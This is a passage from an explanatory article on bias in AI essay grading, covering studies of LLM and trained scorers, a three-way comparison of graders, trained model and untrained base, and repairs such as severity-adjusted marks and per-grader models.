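The direction of the offset also varies. On four sets of American essays, all 11 models Sunkavalli tested gave lower marks than the trained human graders, by 1% to 42% of the scale. The two human graders differed by only about 1%. But Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on research in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than people did. A school therefore has to measure the offset on its own essays.

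Corsi and colleagues show that results can depend on the particular model and prompt. They tried 27 prompts with each of three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) on the British universities' psychology assignments, marked out of 100. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points depending on the prompt, while GPT's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. The best prompt was different for each model. Giving the models the university's full rubric helped none of them and made Gemini clearly worse.

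The models' accuracy also varied between universities. Their combined marks missed the human mark by 8.3 points on average at Manchester Metropolitan and by 5.2 at Cambridge. The mix of marks at each university accounted for only 0.4 points of the difference, even though the models mark very good and very weak work badly. The rest appeared between assignments with similar human marks, so the cause could be the assignments, the students' writing or the consistency of the human marking.

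Using several models didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap must come from noise in the human marks, since a human mark that is too high or too low makes every model look wrong in the same direction. Even so, a school can't treat agreement between two zero-shot graders as proof that either is right.

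All three models also marked weak work too high and strong work too low. Noise in the human marks exaggerates this pattern as well. To check for this, Sunkavalli took essays marked by two graders, sorted them by one grader's marks and measured the models' errors against the other's. The pattern remained on two sets of essays, was absent on a third and was reversed on the fourth.

Comparing how strongly human and model marks correlate with essay length can mislead, because random errors in the model's marks weaken the correlation. On the American school essays, Kucia and colleagues found a correlation with length of 0.71 for human marks and 0.47 for Llama's. They conclude that the model rewards length less than people do, but random errors alone could produce that difference. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the model's marks and the human marks. If the model's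 marks were the human marks plus random errors, their correlation with length would be about 0.71 × 0.6, or 0.43.

On the essays by English learners, by contrast, the model's marks correlated more strongly with length than the human marks did (0.33 against 0.18). Random errors can't explain an increase, so the model did follow length, or something that goes with it, more closely than the graders did. In a third collection, the two correlations were nearly equal. Longer essays may also be better, so none of these correlations is a measure of bias. But a model trained on marks that rise so strongly with length will learn to use length as a predictor.

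### Bias in a trained model that its graders don't have

A trained model can also score a group differently from the way its graders do. According to The Hechinger Report, e-rater, an older ETS scoring engine, gave test takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human graders did on the TOEFL, an English test. One possible reason is that some of them had memorised well-structured paragraphs. E-rater didn't detect when these were off topic, as human graders did. A later system from a 2021 competition, built on the language model BERT, also scored Asian Americans higher than human graders did. Both errors are in the opposite direction to GPT-4o's, so AI graders don't share a single bias for or against Asian students.

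Severity can differ in the same way. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) compared human graders with a trained model and a general language model on answers written by teachers. The trained model graded most strictly, the general model most leniently, and the human graders were in between.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest recent study of a fine-tuned language model. Gayed tested a version of Gemma 3, fine-tuned on 480 TOEFL essays about two topics, on 12,100 other essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The public data include only a low, medium or high band for each essay. Within every band, the model scored speakers of European languages above speakers of East Asian languages, by 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30 points on a five-point scale.

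Gayed then checked whether the model favoured the language groups that had written the most training essays, and found that it didn't. Korean and Spanish speakers had written nearly the same number (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Chinese speakers had written the most, 83, and also scored below average.

This rules out one explanation but not inheritance, because a model inherits bias from the marks its training essays received, regardless of how many essays there were. If the graders had been harsh on all 56 Korean essays, the count would be the same. Gayed also didn't test Gemma without the fine-tuning, so the offset could also come from the base model.

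Much of the offset may not be bias. Of the German speakers' essays, 61% were in the high band, compared with only 17% of the Japanese speakers' essays, so a German speaker's "medium" essay is more likely to be near the top of the band, or to be a good essay that was marked too low by chance. Across the 11 languages, the offsets in Gayed's tables correlate at 0.94 with the share of essays in the high band. If each group's marks follow a bell curve and a quarter of their variation is noise, even a perfect model would show gaps of roughly 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25 in the three bands. That would leave a sizeable unexplained gap only in the medium band.

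A trained model can have biases that don't come from its labels, though e-rater is a clearer example of this than the fine-tuned Gemma. Gayed has published the fine-tuned weights and the original Gemma is open, so anyone with the essays could run the missing comparison between the two.

### Graders, trained model and untrained base

To find the source of a penalty, an auditor measures it on the same essays in the graders' marks, in the trained model's scores, and in the scores of the same version of the model before it was trained on those marks. The essays can be matched pairs or come from two groups of students.

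Suppose graders take 0.50 marks off chatty versions, the trained model takes off 0.45 and the base takes off 0.10. Training has moved the model most of the way from its old habit to the graders' habit:

share of the way = (trained − base) ÷ (graders − base) = (0.45 − 0.10) ÷ (0.50 − 0.10) = 88%

The labels are the likely source of the penalty. Now suppose the graders take off nothing, the trained model takes off 0.30 and the base model takes off 0.35. Training has then closed (0.30 − 0.35) ÷ (0 − 0.35), or 14%, of the gap between the base model and the graders. The base model already had the penalty, and training on the graders' fair marks removed only a little of it.

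| Graders | Trained model | Untrained base | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | The labels |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | The base model |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Unclear: either could be enough |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | Something in the training, such as who marked which essays |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | The base model; the graders' penalty did not pass into the trained model |

When all three penalties are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, and grading more essays won't fix that. The auditor can train the same base model on marks that don't include the penalty, such as reference scores or the marks of a teacher who doesn't mind chattiness. If the new model deducts much less than 0.40, the ordinary labels were maintaining the penalty. If it still deducts about 0.40, the penalty comes from the base model and persists through training.

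The labels may be the source of the bias even in the fourth row, where they appear not to be. As with the English learners' essays, a severe teacher may have marked most of the chatty ones. An auditor who sees this pattern should first check how the school assigned essays to teachers. Other possible causes are a shortage of good chatty essays in the training set and a feature that happens to correlate with chattiness.

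The graders' penalty is usually the least certain of the three. With 100 pairs, typical margins of error are about 0.16 for teachers and 0.05 for a model. In the first case, the difference between the trained model and its base is far too large to be chance. But the graders' true penalty could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.66, so the share could be from about 60% to more than 100%. The auditor can say that training added most of the model's penalty, but should not report "88% inherited".

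The comparison also requires all three to use the scale in the same way. If the base model's marks are only half as spread out as the graders', its penalty of 0.10 equals 0.20 on their scale. The share in the first case is then 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or 83%, which doesn't change the conclusion, though the adjustment could change it in other cases.

The base model should receive the same rubric and instructions as the trained model. Because zero-shot scores depend heavily on the prompt, the auditor should repeat the test with two or three other wordings. If the base model deducts 0.10 with one prompt and 0.40 with another, the comparison can't show how much of the trained model's 0.45 deduction came from training.

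If the comparison uses groups of real students instead of pairs, each of the three results is a gap between groups, and part of that gap may reflect the quality of the work. Suppose native speakers outscore English learners by 0.8 in the graders' marks, 0.75 in the trained model's and 0.4 in the base model's, on comparable scales. All three scored the same essays, so training clearly widened the model's gap. But the figures don't show which gap is fair, because the base model may be missing a real difference in quality that the graders noticed.

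Some models can't grade zero-shot. A model that predicts marks from a list of features can't grade until someone fits it, and a small language model such as BERT can't follow a rubric. For these, the auditor has to train a second copy on reference scores or on other teachers' marks. A vendor may also refuse to reveal its base model. Testing a different general model is a poor substitute, because a penalty in one model is weak evidence about how another grades.

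### Choosing between the kinds of grading

A trained model is the better choice when a school has plenty of marks from several graders and has checked them against reference scores. The school then knows whose standard the model applies, and changes in the prompt are less likely to affect its grades. However, the model also learns any bias the graders share.

Zero-shot grading avoids the biases of a school's own teachers, but it introduces tendencies from the general model that the school didn't choose and can't trace. These also affect more students, because a penalty in a popular model applies at every school that uses it, while a penalty learned from five teachers affects only one school.

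Zero-shot scores need particular care near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, one of the harsher models in Sunkavalli's study wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged against human grades. After a correction based on 100 marked essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

Few-shot grading needs only a few marked essays, so each mark has a large influence. A harsh mark on one of four examples can affect every student's grade, whereas one among 5,000 training essays has little effect. The examples should therefore be essays that several graders have marked carefully.

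The three-way comparison can also help a school choose between the trained model and its untrained base. In the first case, switching to the base would cut the penalty for chattiness from 0.45 to 0.10, though the school would still have to check the base's accuracy and other biases. In the second case, switching would raise the penalty from 0.30 to 0.35.

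## Reducing learned bias and checking that the repair worked

If the comparison with an untrained base suggests that a penalty comes from the labels, the developer has to change the labels or how the model learns from them. There are six main repairs.

| Repair | What it needs | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning work to graders at random | Control over who marks what, before marking starts | Penalties that arise because a severe grader marked most of one group's work |
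| More graders per piece | Time or money | Noise, and some of the effect of uneven assignment |
| Severity-adjusted marks | Graders' identities, and essays that several graders marked | Differences in overall severity |
| A separate prediction for each grader | Graders' identities, and plenty of essays from each | The influence of any grader whom the school leaves out |
| Dropping suspect marks | A reliable sign that a mark is suspect | Errors in the marks it drops |
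| Adding or reweighting data for a disadvantaged group | More work from the group, or a record of who belongs to it | Errors that arise because the model saw too little of the group's work |

None of these reliably removes a penalty that all the graders share, because the standard still comes from the same graders' marks.

### Changing which marks count

Random assignment takes little effort, but it has to happen before the marking. If teachers have already marked their own classes, reweighting can partly replace it. For example, the teacher who marked everything 1 point low had 320 of the 400 English learners' essays but only about 15% of the rest, so the model learned to score the English learners' style 0.65 points too low. In training, the developer can count each of those 320 essays as a quarter of an essay and each of the other 80 as four, which gives the severe teacher 20% of the weight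 among English learners. If the developer also raises the teacher's share of the other essays to 20%, both groups' scores will be 0.2 points too low on average, and the gap between them disappears.

The weighting reduces precision. Eighty essays now have most of the total weight, so the 400 together are about as informative as 123 equally weighted ones. The method also assumes that the English learners in the severe teacher's class write about as well as those in other classes.

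Giving more weight to all of a disadvantaged group's essays is riskier. It can help if the model has seen too few of the group's good essays, a shortage that BRIDGE fills with rewritten answers. But if the group's labels are biased, the extra weight makes the model learn more of the bias. In the regularisation example, a penalty of 0.6 in the labels of 50 dialect essays became a learned penalty of 0.2. If the developer counts each of those essays ten times, the learned penalty rises to 0.6 × 500/600, or 0.5.

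Extra graders mostly reduce noise. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, analysed five years of marks from a large essay exam. They estimated that graders typically shifted a final grade by about 2 points out of 50, and that 10% of essays got a score at least 5 points away from their actual quality. Most of this came from inconsistency rather than bias. A second marking would help those students a lot, but it would help a model less because the model averages out inconsistency anyway.

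Whether dropping suspect marks reduces bias depends on how the developer identifies them. Amorim and colleagues used the wording of graders' comments. Without comments, a developer might drop marks that are far from the other graders' marks, but this can make the labels more biased when most graders share a bias. Suppose four of five teachers take a point off dialect essays and the fifth marks them fairly. The fifth teacher's marks are the unusual ones, and dropping them raises the average penalty in the labels from 0.8 to 1.0 points.

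### Training on severity-adjusted marks

Masaki Uto and Masashi Okano introduced a two-stage repair in 2020 and published the journal version, *Learning Automated Essay Scoring Models Using Item-Response-Theory-Based Scores*, in 2021. The method first estimates each essay's quality, adjusting for who marked it, and then trains the scoring model on that estimate.

The first stage uses an extended version of the many-facet model. When all the essays answer one question, it is:

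log-odds of the higher mark = grader's consistency × (essay's quality − grader's severity at that step)

Consistency measures how sharply a grader separates better essays from worse ones. Severity can differ at each step of the scale, so the model can represent a grader who readily gives 4s but hardly ever gives a 5. It therefore corrects for bunched scores as well as general harshness.

Estimates from *評価者特性を考慮した項目反応モデルを組み込んだ深層学習自動採点手法* (Okano, 2022), a Japanese master's thesis on the method, show how much an essay's mark can depend on the grader. For the most lenient of 38 graders, consistency was 2.63 and severity at the step from 4 to 5 was −0.41. An essay of average quality has a value of 0, so the log-odds of a 5 over a 4 were 2.63 × 0.41, or 1.08, which makes a 5 about three times as likely as a 4. Across all the steps, this grader would give an average essay a 5 about 74% of the time,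 while the harshest grader would give the same essay a 3 about 81% of the time. Training a model on raw marks would treat both the 5 and the 3 as measures of the essay alone.

*Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* (Uto and Aramaki, 2024) also describes the rest of the method, which works as follows.

1. A program fits the formula to all the marks, which gives every training essay a quality estimate. Nearly all of these lie between −3 and 3.
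2. The developer rescales the estimates to run from 0 to 1 and trains the scoring model to predict them from the text, minimising squared error.
3. For a new essay, the model predicts the quality. The program then works out the mark that each grader would be expected to give, and reports the average.

If the lenient and the harsh grader were the only two, we would expect them to give an average essay 4.7 and 3.0, so the student would get the mean, about 3.8. The mark would no longer depend on which of them graded the essay, but it would still reflect how severe the two are on average.

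A simpler version of Uto and Okano's idea may be enough. *Neural Networks or Linguistic Features?*, a study of essays by native speakers and language learners, applied the idea to essays with at least two marks each, but adjusted only for graders' overall severity to keep the model simple.

Assuming that each grader's severity is fixed can be wrong if their standards drift. Suppose a teacher marks essays 0.6 too low in the first week and 0.2 too low in the last. Adding 0.4 to every mark leaves the first week's essays 0.2 too low and puts the last week's 0.2 too high. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* lets each grader's severity change from day to day. The researchers collected marks over four days from ten ordinary graders and from others they had told to become harsher or more lenient over that time.

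The adjustment also needs overlap between graders, as Okano points out, but Uto and Aramaki found a method that can partly replace it. They train a scoring model on one group of graders' adjusted marks and run it on the essays that a second group marked. They use the predictions to estimate roughly how able the second group's students are, and so how severe its graders are. In a test where lenient graders had marked strong students and harsh graders had marked weak ones, the typical error in the second group's estimated severity was 0.75 units with no link between the groups. It fell to 0.42 with the scoring model, 0.46 with five essays marked by both groups, and 0.31 with ten. A school that can get ten essays marked by both groups may therefore do as well or better without the scoring model. Bias in the scoring model can also distort the estimates. If the model underrates the second group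 of students' style of writing, those students will look weaker, and their graders more lenient, than they are.

### What the experiment with 38 graders found

The ASAP collection doesn't identify its graders, so Uto and Okano recruited their own through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The 38 graders, all native English speakers, marked 1,805 ASAP essays on one topic, using a scale of 1 to 5. About four graders marked each essay, and each grader marked around 195 essays. The graders received no training, and their individual average marks ranged from 3.03 to 4.49.

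To test the repair, the researchers kept one randomly chosen mark for each essay, trained models on those marks, and scored each essay with a model that hadn't been trained on it. They did this ten times with different random draws, then compared all 45 pairs of score sets. If it matters who happened to mark an essay, models trained on different draws will disagree.

Okano and Uto (2020) report an early version with 37 graders in *アノテータのバイアスに頑健な小論文自動採点手法* ("An essay scoring method robust to annotator bias"). The figures are quadratic weighted kappas between draws.

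| | Raw marks | Adjusted marks |
|---|---|---|
| The marks themselves | 0.409 | 0.454 |
| Scores from models trained on them | 0.678 | 0.785 |

Adjusting a single mark made it only slightly more reliable, because most of its error was noise. Training on many essays removed much more of the error, raising agreement from 0.409 to 0.678 without any adjustment. Adjusting the marks added another 0.107. The comparison slightly favours the adjusted models, because the researchers estimated each grader's tendencies from all the marks, including those they discarded.

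Okano's thesis repeats the test with more kinds of model. This time, half of the essays kept all their marks and half kept one. The thesis also adds a combined method, in which the network learns the graders' tendencies and the essays' quality together, using the text to help identify harsh marks. These are the results for an older type of neural network and for BERT.

| Agreement between draws | Raw marks | Two-stage | Combined |
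|---|---|---|---|
| Older network, ordinary kappa | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Older network, quadratic weighted kappa | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Older network, correlation | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| BERT, ordinary kappa | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| BERT, quadratic weighted kappa | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| BERT, correlation | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Adjustment clearly helps the older network on most measures but makes little difference for BERT, where the two-stage method does worse on quadratic weighted kappa. One likely reason is that the two-stage models avoided very high and very low scores. A narrower spread reduces chance disagreement, which lowers kappa even when the errors are no larger. Okano notes that bunched scores distort the average errors in the opposite direction, by making them smaller. For example, a model that gave every essay a 3 would show no error between draws.

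A second, more convincing test in the thesis used the estimated tendencies to predict the marks that individual graders gave to essays outside the training set. BERT's quadratic weighted kappa with those marks was 0.64 when the model was trained on raw marks, 0.69 with the two-stage method and 0.74 with the combined one. The model trained on raw marks was bound to do worse because it couldn't distinguish between graders, but the gains still show that the estimated tendencies are real habits that carry over to new essays.

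Neither test can detect a bias that all the graders share. If all 38 disliked slang, all ten models would learn the dislike and their scores would still agree. The draws were also random, which is when severity does the least harm. The experiment didn't test what happens when a harsh grader scores most of one group's essays, where adjustment should help most.

*Leveraging AI Graders for Missing Score Imputation to Achieve Accurate Ability Estimation* (Uto and Ito, 2025), a later paper from Uto's group, uses automated scores to fill in marks that human graders had no time to give. It compares the resulting ability estimates with those from the complete set of human marks, so a penalty that all the graders applied would count as correct and go undetected.

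### A separate prediction for each grader

A developer can train a model to predict the mark each grader would give, instead of adjusting the marks. *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring* (Gaudeau, 2025), a doctoral research plan, proposes three designs. One uses a separate model for each grader. The other two use a single network that outputs several marks at once, and they differ in how much of the network the graders share. Gaudeau planned to test the designs on ELLIPSE, a set of 6,482 essays each marked by two or three people, but had no results yet.

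The plan also turns disagreement between the predictions into a confidence score:

confidence = 1 − (variance of the predicted marks ÷ largest possible variance)

For three marks on a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible variance is about 3.56. Predictions of 3, 3 and 3 have a confidence of 1. Predictions of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average, but a variance of 2.67 and a confidence of 0.25. A school could send essays with low confidence, like the second example, to a teacher. High confidence doesn't rule out a bias that all three predictions share, though.

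Results so far come mostly from other kinds of judgement, such as whether a comment is hateful. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) summarises them and reports that models of individual annotators do about as well as models trained on the majority's label, and sometimes better. The gains often come from learning a particular person's habits rather than a demographic group's, so a developer can't expect to use graders' age or gender in place of their identities. In grading, the small gains that Zhang and colleagues got from teacher identities also suggest that modelling individuals can help, as does Okano's combined method, which in effect models individual graders.

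The graders who most need separate treatment may be the hardest to model. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several methods for predicting individual annotators' ratings on a large collection of datasets with ratings on an ordered scale. The methods were generally better at predicting annotators who tended to agree with others, but not significantly better at predicting those who had supplied more ratings. So a school can't assume that collecting more marks from its harshest teacher will let a model predict that teacher's marks accurately.

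An overall average can hide this problem. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition in modelling disagreement, measures how far each prediction is from the annotator's actual rating and averages the distances. If a model misses four teachers' marks by 0.3 and a fifth teacher's by 1.0, the average is only 0.44. An auditor should ask for each teacher's error separately.

### Whose standard to apply

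When a model predicts each teacher's mark separately, someone has to decide how to turn those predictions into one grade. An ordinary model outputs only a single grade, so this choice is hidden. Suppose the model predicts that five teachers would give a new essay 3.8, 3.6, 3.5, 3.4 and 2.7. The grade could be the average, 3.4, the median, 3.5, or the mark predicted for the student's own teacher, which is 2.7 if that teacher is the harsh one.

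Unlike training on pooled marks, averaging the five predictions removes the gap that uneven assignment caused in the English-learner example, provided the model has learned each teacher's standard accurately. The average is then 0.2 too low for every student. The school can also leave out a teacher whose marks failed the audit.

Some differences between teachers may be worth keeping. Gaudeau argues that no rubric can cover everything students write, that no single standard of good writing exists, and that merging marks into one label hides which essays the graders disagreed on. A teacher who has spent a term on the use of evidence may reasonably weigh evidence more heavily, and feedback with the same emphasis will make more sense to the class.

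The argument for one standard is that a university or an employer sees a 3 without knowing who gave it. Two students who hand in equally good essays should not get different grades because they were scheduled into different teachers' classes. An appeal is also easier to settle against one published standard than against five teachers' unwritten ones.

Whether a model should apply one standard or each teacher's own should depend on how the mark is used. For anything that counts towards a final result, the stronger argument is for one standard, because students can't choose their teacher. For practice essays and feedback, a teacher's own emphasis is acceptable if the rubric leaves room for it. The school can still remove that teacher's severity, since general harshness teaches the student nothing. A penalty for a group of students, or for a style that the rubric allows, isn't legitimate in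 either case. If the model applied each teacher's own standard, it would repeat that penalty for the students who already face it in class.

### A repair worked through

Suppose the school has 5,000 essays, of which 1,000 are chatty and 4,000 are formal. All five teachers take 0.3 off for chattiness. One of them also marks everything 0.8 too low, and this teacher marked 600 of the chatty essays (60%) and 400 of the formal ones (10%).

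For essays that deserve a 4, the average labels are as follows.

| | Formal | Chatty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved mark | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Raw label | 3.92 | 3.22 | 0.70 |
| Severity-adjusted label | 3.84 | 3.54 | 0.30 |

The raw label for chatty essays is 4 − 0.3 − (0.6 × 0.8), or 3.22. A model trained on the raw labels learns to take 0.70 off chatty essays, more than twice the penalty any teacher applied.

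The school has all five teachers mark the same 50 essays and finds that one teacher's marks average 0.8 below those of the other four. Averaged across all five teachers, this severity is 0.16, so the school adds 0.64 to each of the harsh teacher's marks and subtracts 0.16 from everyone else's. All the marks now follow the same standard, and the gap falls from 0.70 to 0.30. Uneven assignment caused the 0.40 that was removed, and the remaining 0.30 is the penalty all five teachers share.

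For the remaining 0.30, the school needs reference scores. It asks careful graders to mark 100 chatty and 100 formal essays, and explicitly tells them to ignore register. Compared with these scores, the adjusted labels are 0.16 too low on formal essays and 0.46 too low on chatty ones, and the difference of 0.30 is the shared penalty.

The school can have the 1,000 chatty essays marked again under the same instructions, which is reliable but slower and more precise than adding 0.3 to their labels. With 100 essays of each kind, the margin of error is about 0.19, so the true penalty could be as small as 0.1. Adding 0.3 would then favour chatty writers by 0.2. It would also raise every chatty essay's label by the same amount, even if the teachers reacted only to the chattiest. Both methods require someone to decide which training essays are chatty.

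### Checks after a repair

The school then needs new reference scores on essays that it didn't use to train the model or estimate the correction. If it tries several repairs and keeps the one that looks best on the old reference set, part of the apparent success will be luck. It should repeat these checks on the new essays for both the old model and the repaired one.

1. Score new matched pairs. If the repair worked, the penalty for chattiness should be close to zero, with a margin small enough to rule out a penalty that would matter.
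2. Compare scores with the reference scores for each group, looking at the average difference, the difference among students with the same reference score, and the size of the errors. A correct average with larger errors is not a repair.
3. Train one model per teacher on the adjusted marks. The slope between the teachers' original severity and the models' severity was 0.85 in the earlier example and should now be near 0.
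4. Test features that the repair wasn't meant to affect. A model that no longer penalises contractions may still penalise short sentences, which often occur in the same essays.
5. Make edits that ought to lower the mark, such as shuffling the sentences. A repair that flattens every score will reduce the penalty and make the model useless.
6. Check the marks students actually receive, after rounding and any pass mark, and repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary.

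The repair will probably lower agreement with the teachers' old marks, as the worked example shows. Suppose the old model matches the average raw label for each kind of essay and has an average squared error of 0.5, compared with 2 by chance, so its kappa with the old marks is 0.75. The repaired model scores both kinds of essay 0.16 below what they deserve. That puts its scores 0.08 below the old marks on formal essays and 0.62 above them on chatty ones, which adds about 0.08 to its average squared error.

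| Kappa with | Old model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| The teachers' old marks | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Reference scores | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Amorim and colleagues saw the same reversal when they removed suspect marks. But a damaged model would also agree less with the old marks, so lower agreement alone doesn't show that the repair worked. The school should check which kinds of essays the agreement fell on. In the example, the squared error against the old marks rises from 0.5 to about 0.88 on chatty essays and barely changes on formal ones. If it had risen equally on both, the repair would have changed something other than the penalty for chattiness.
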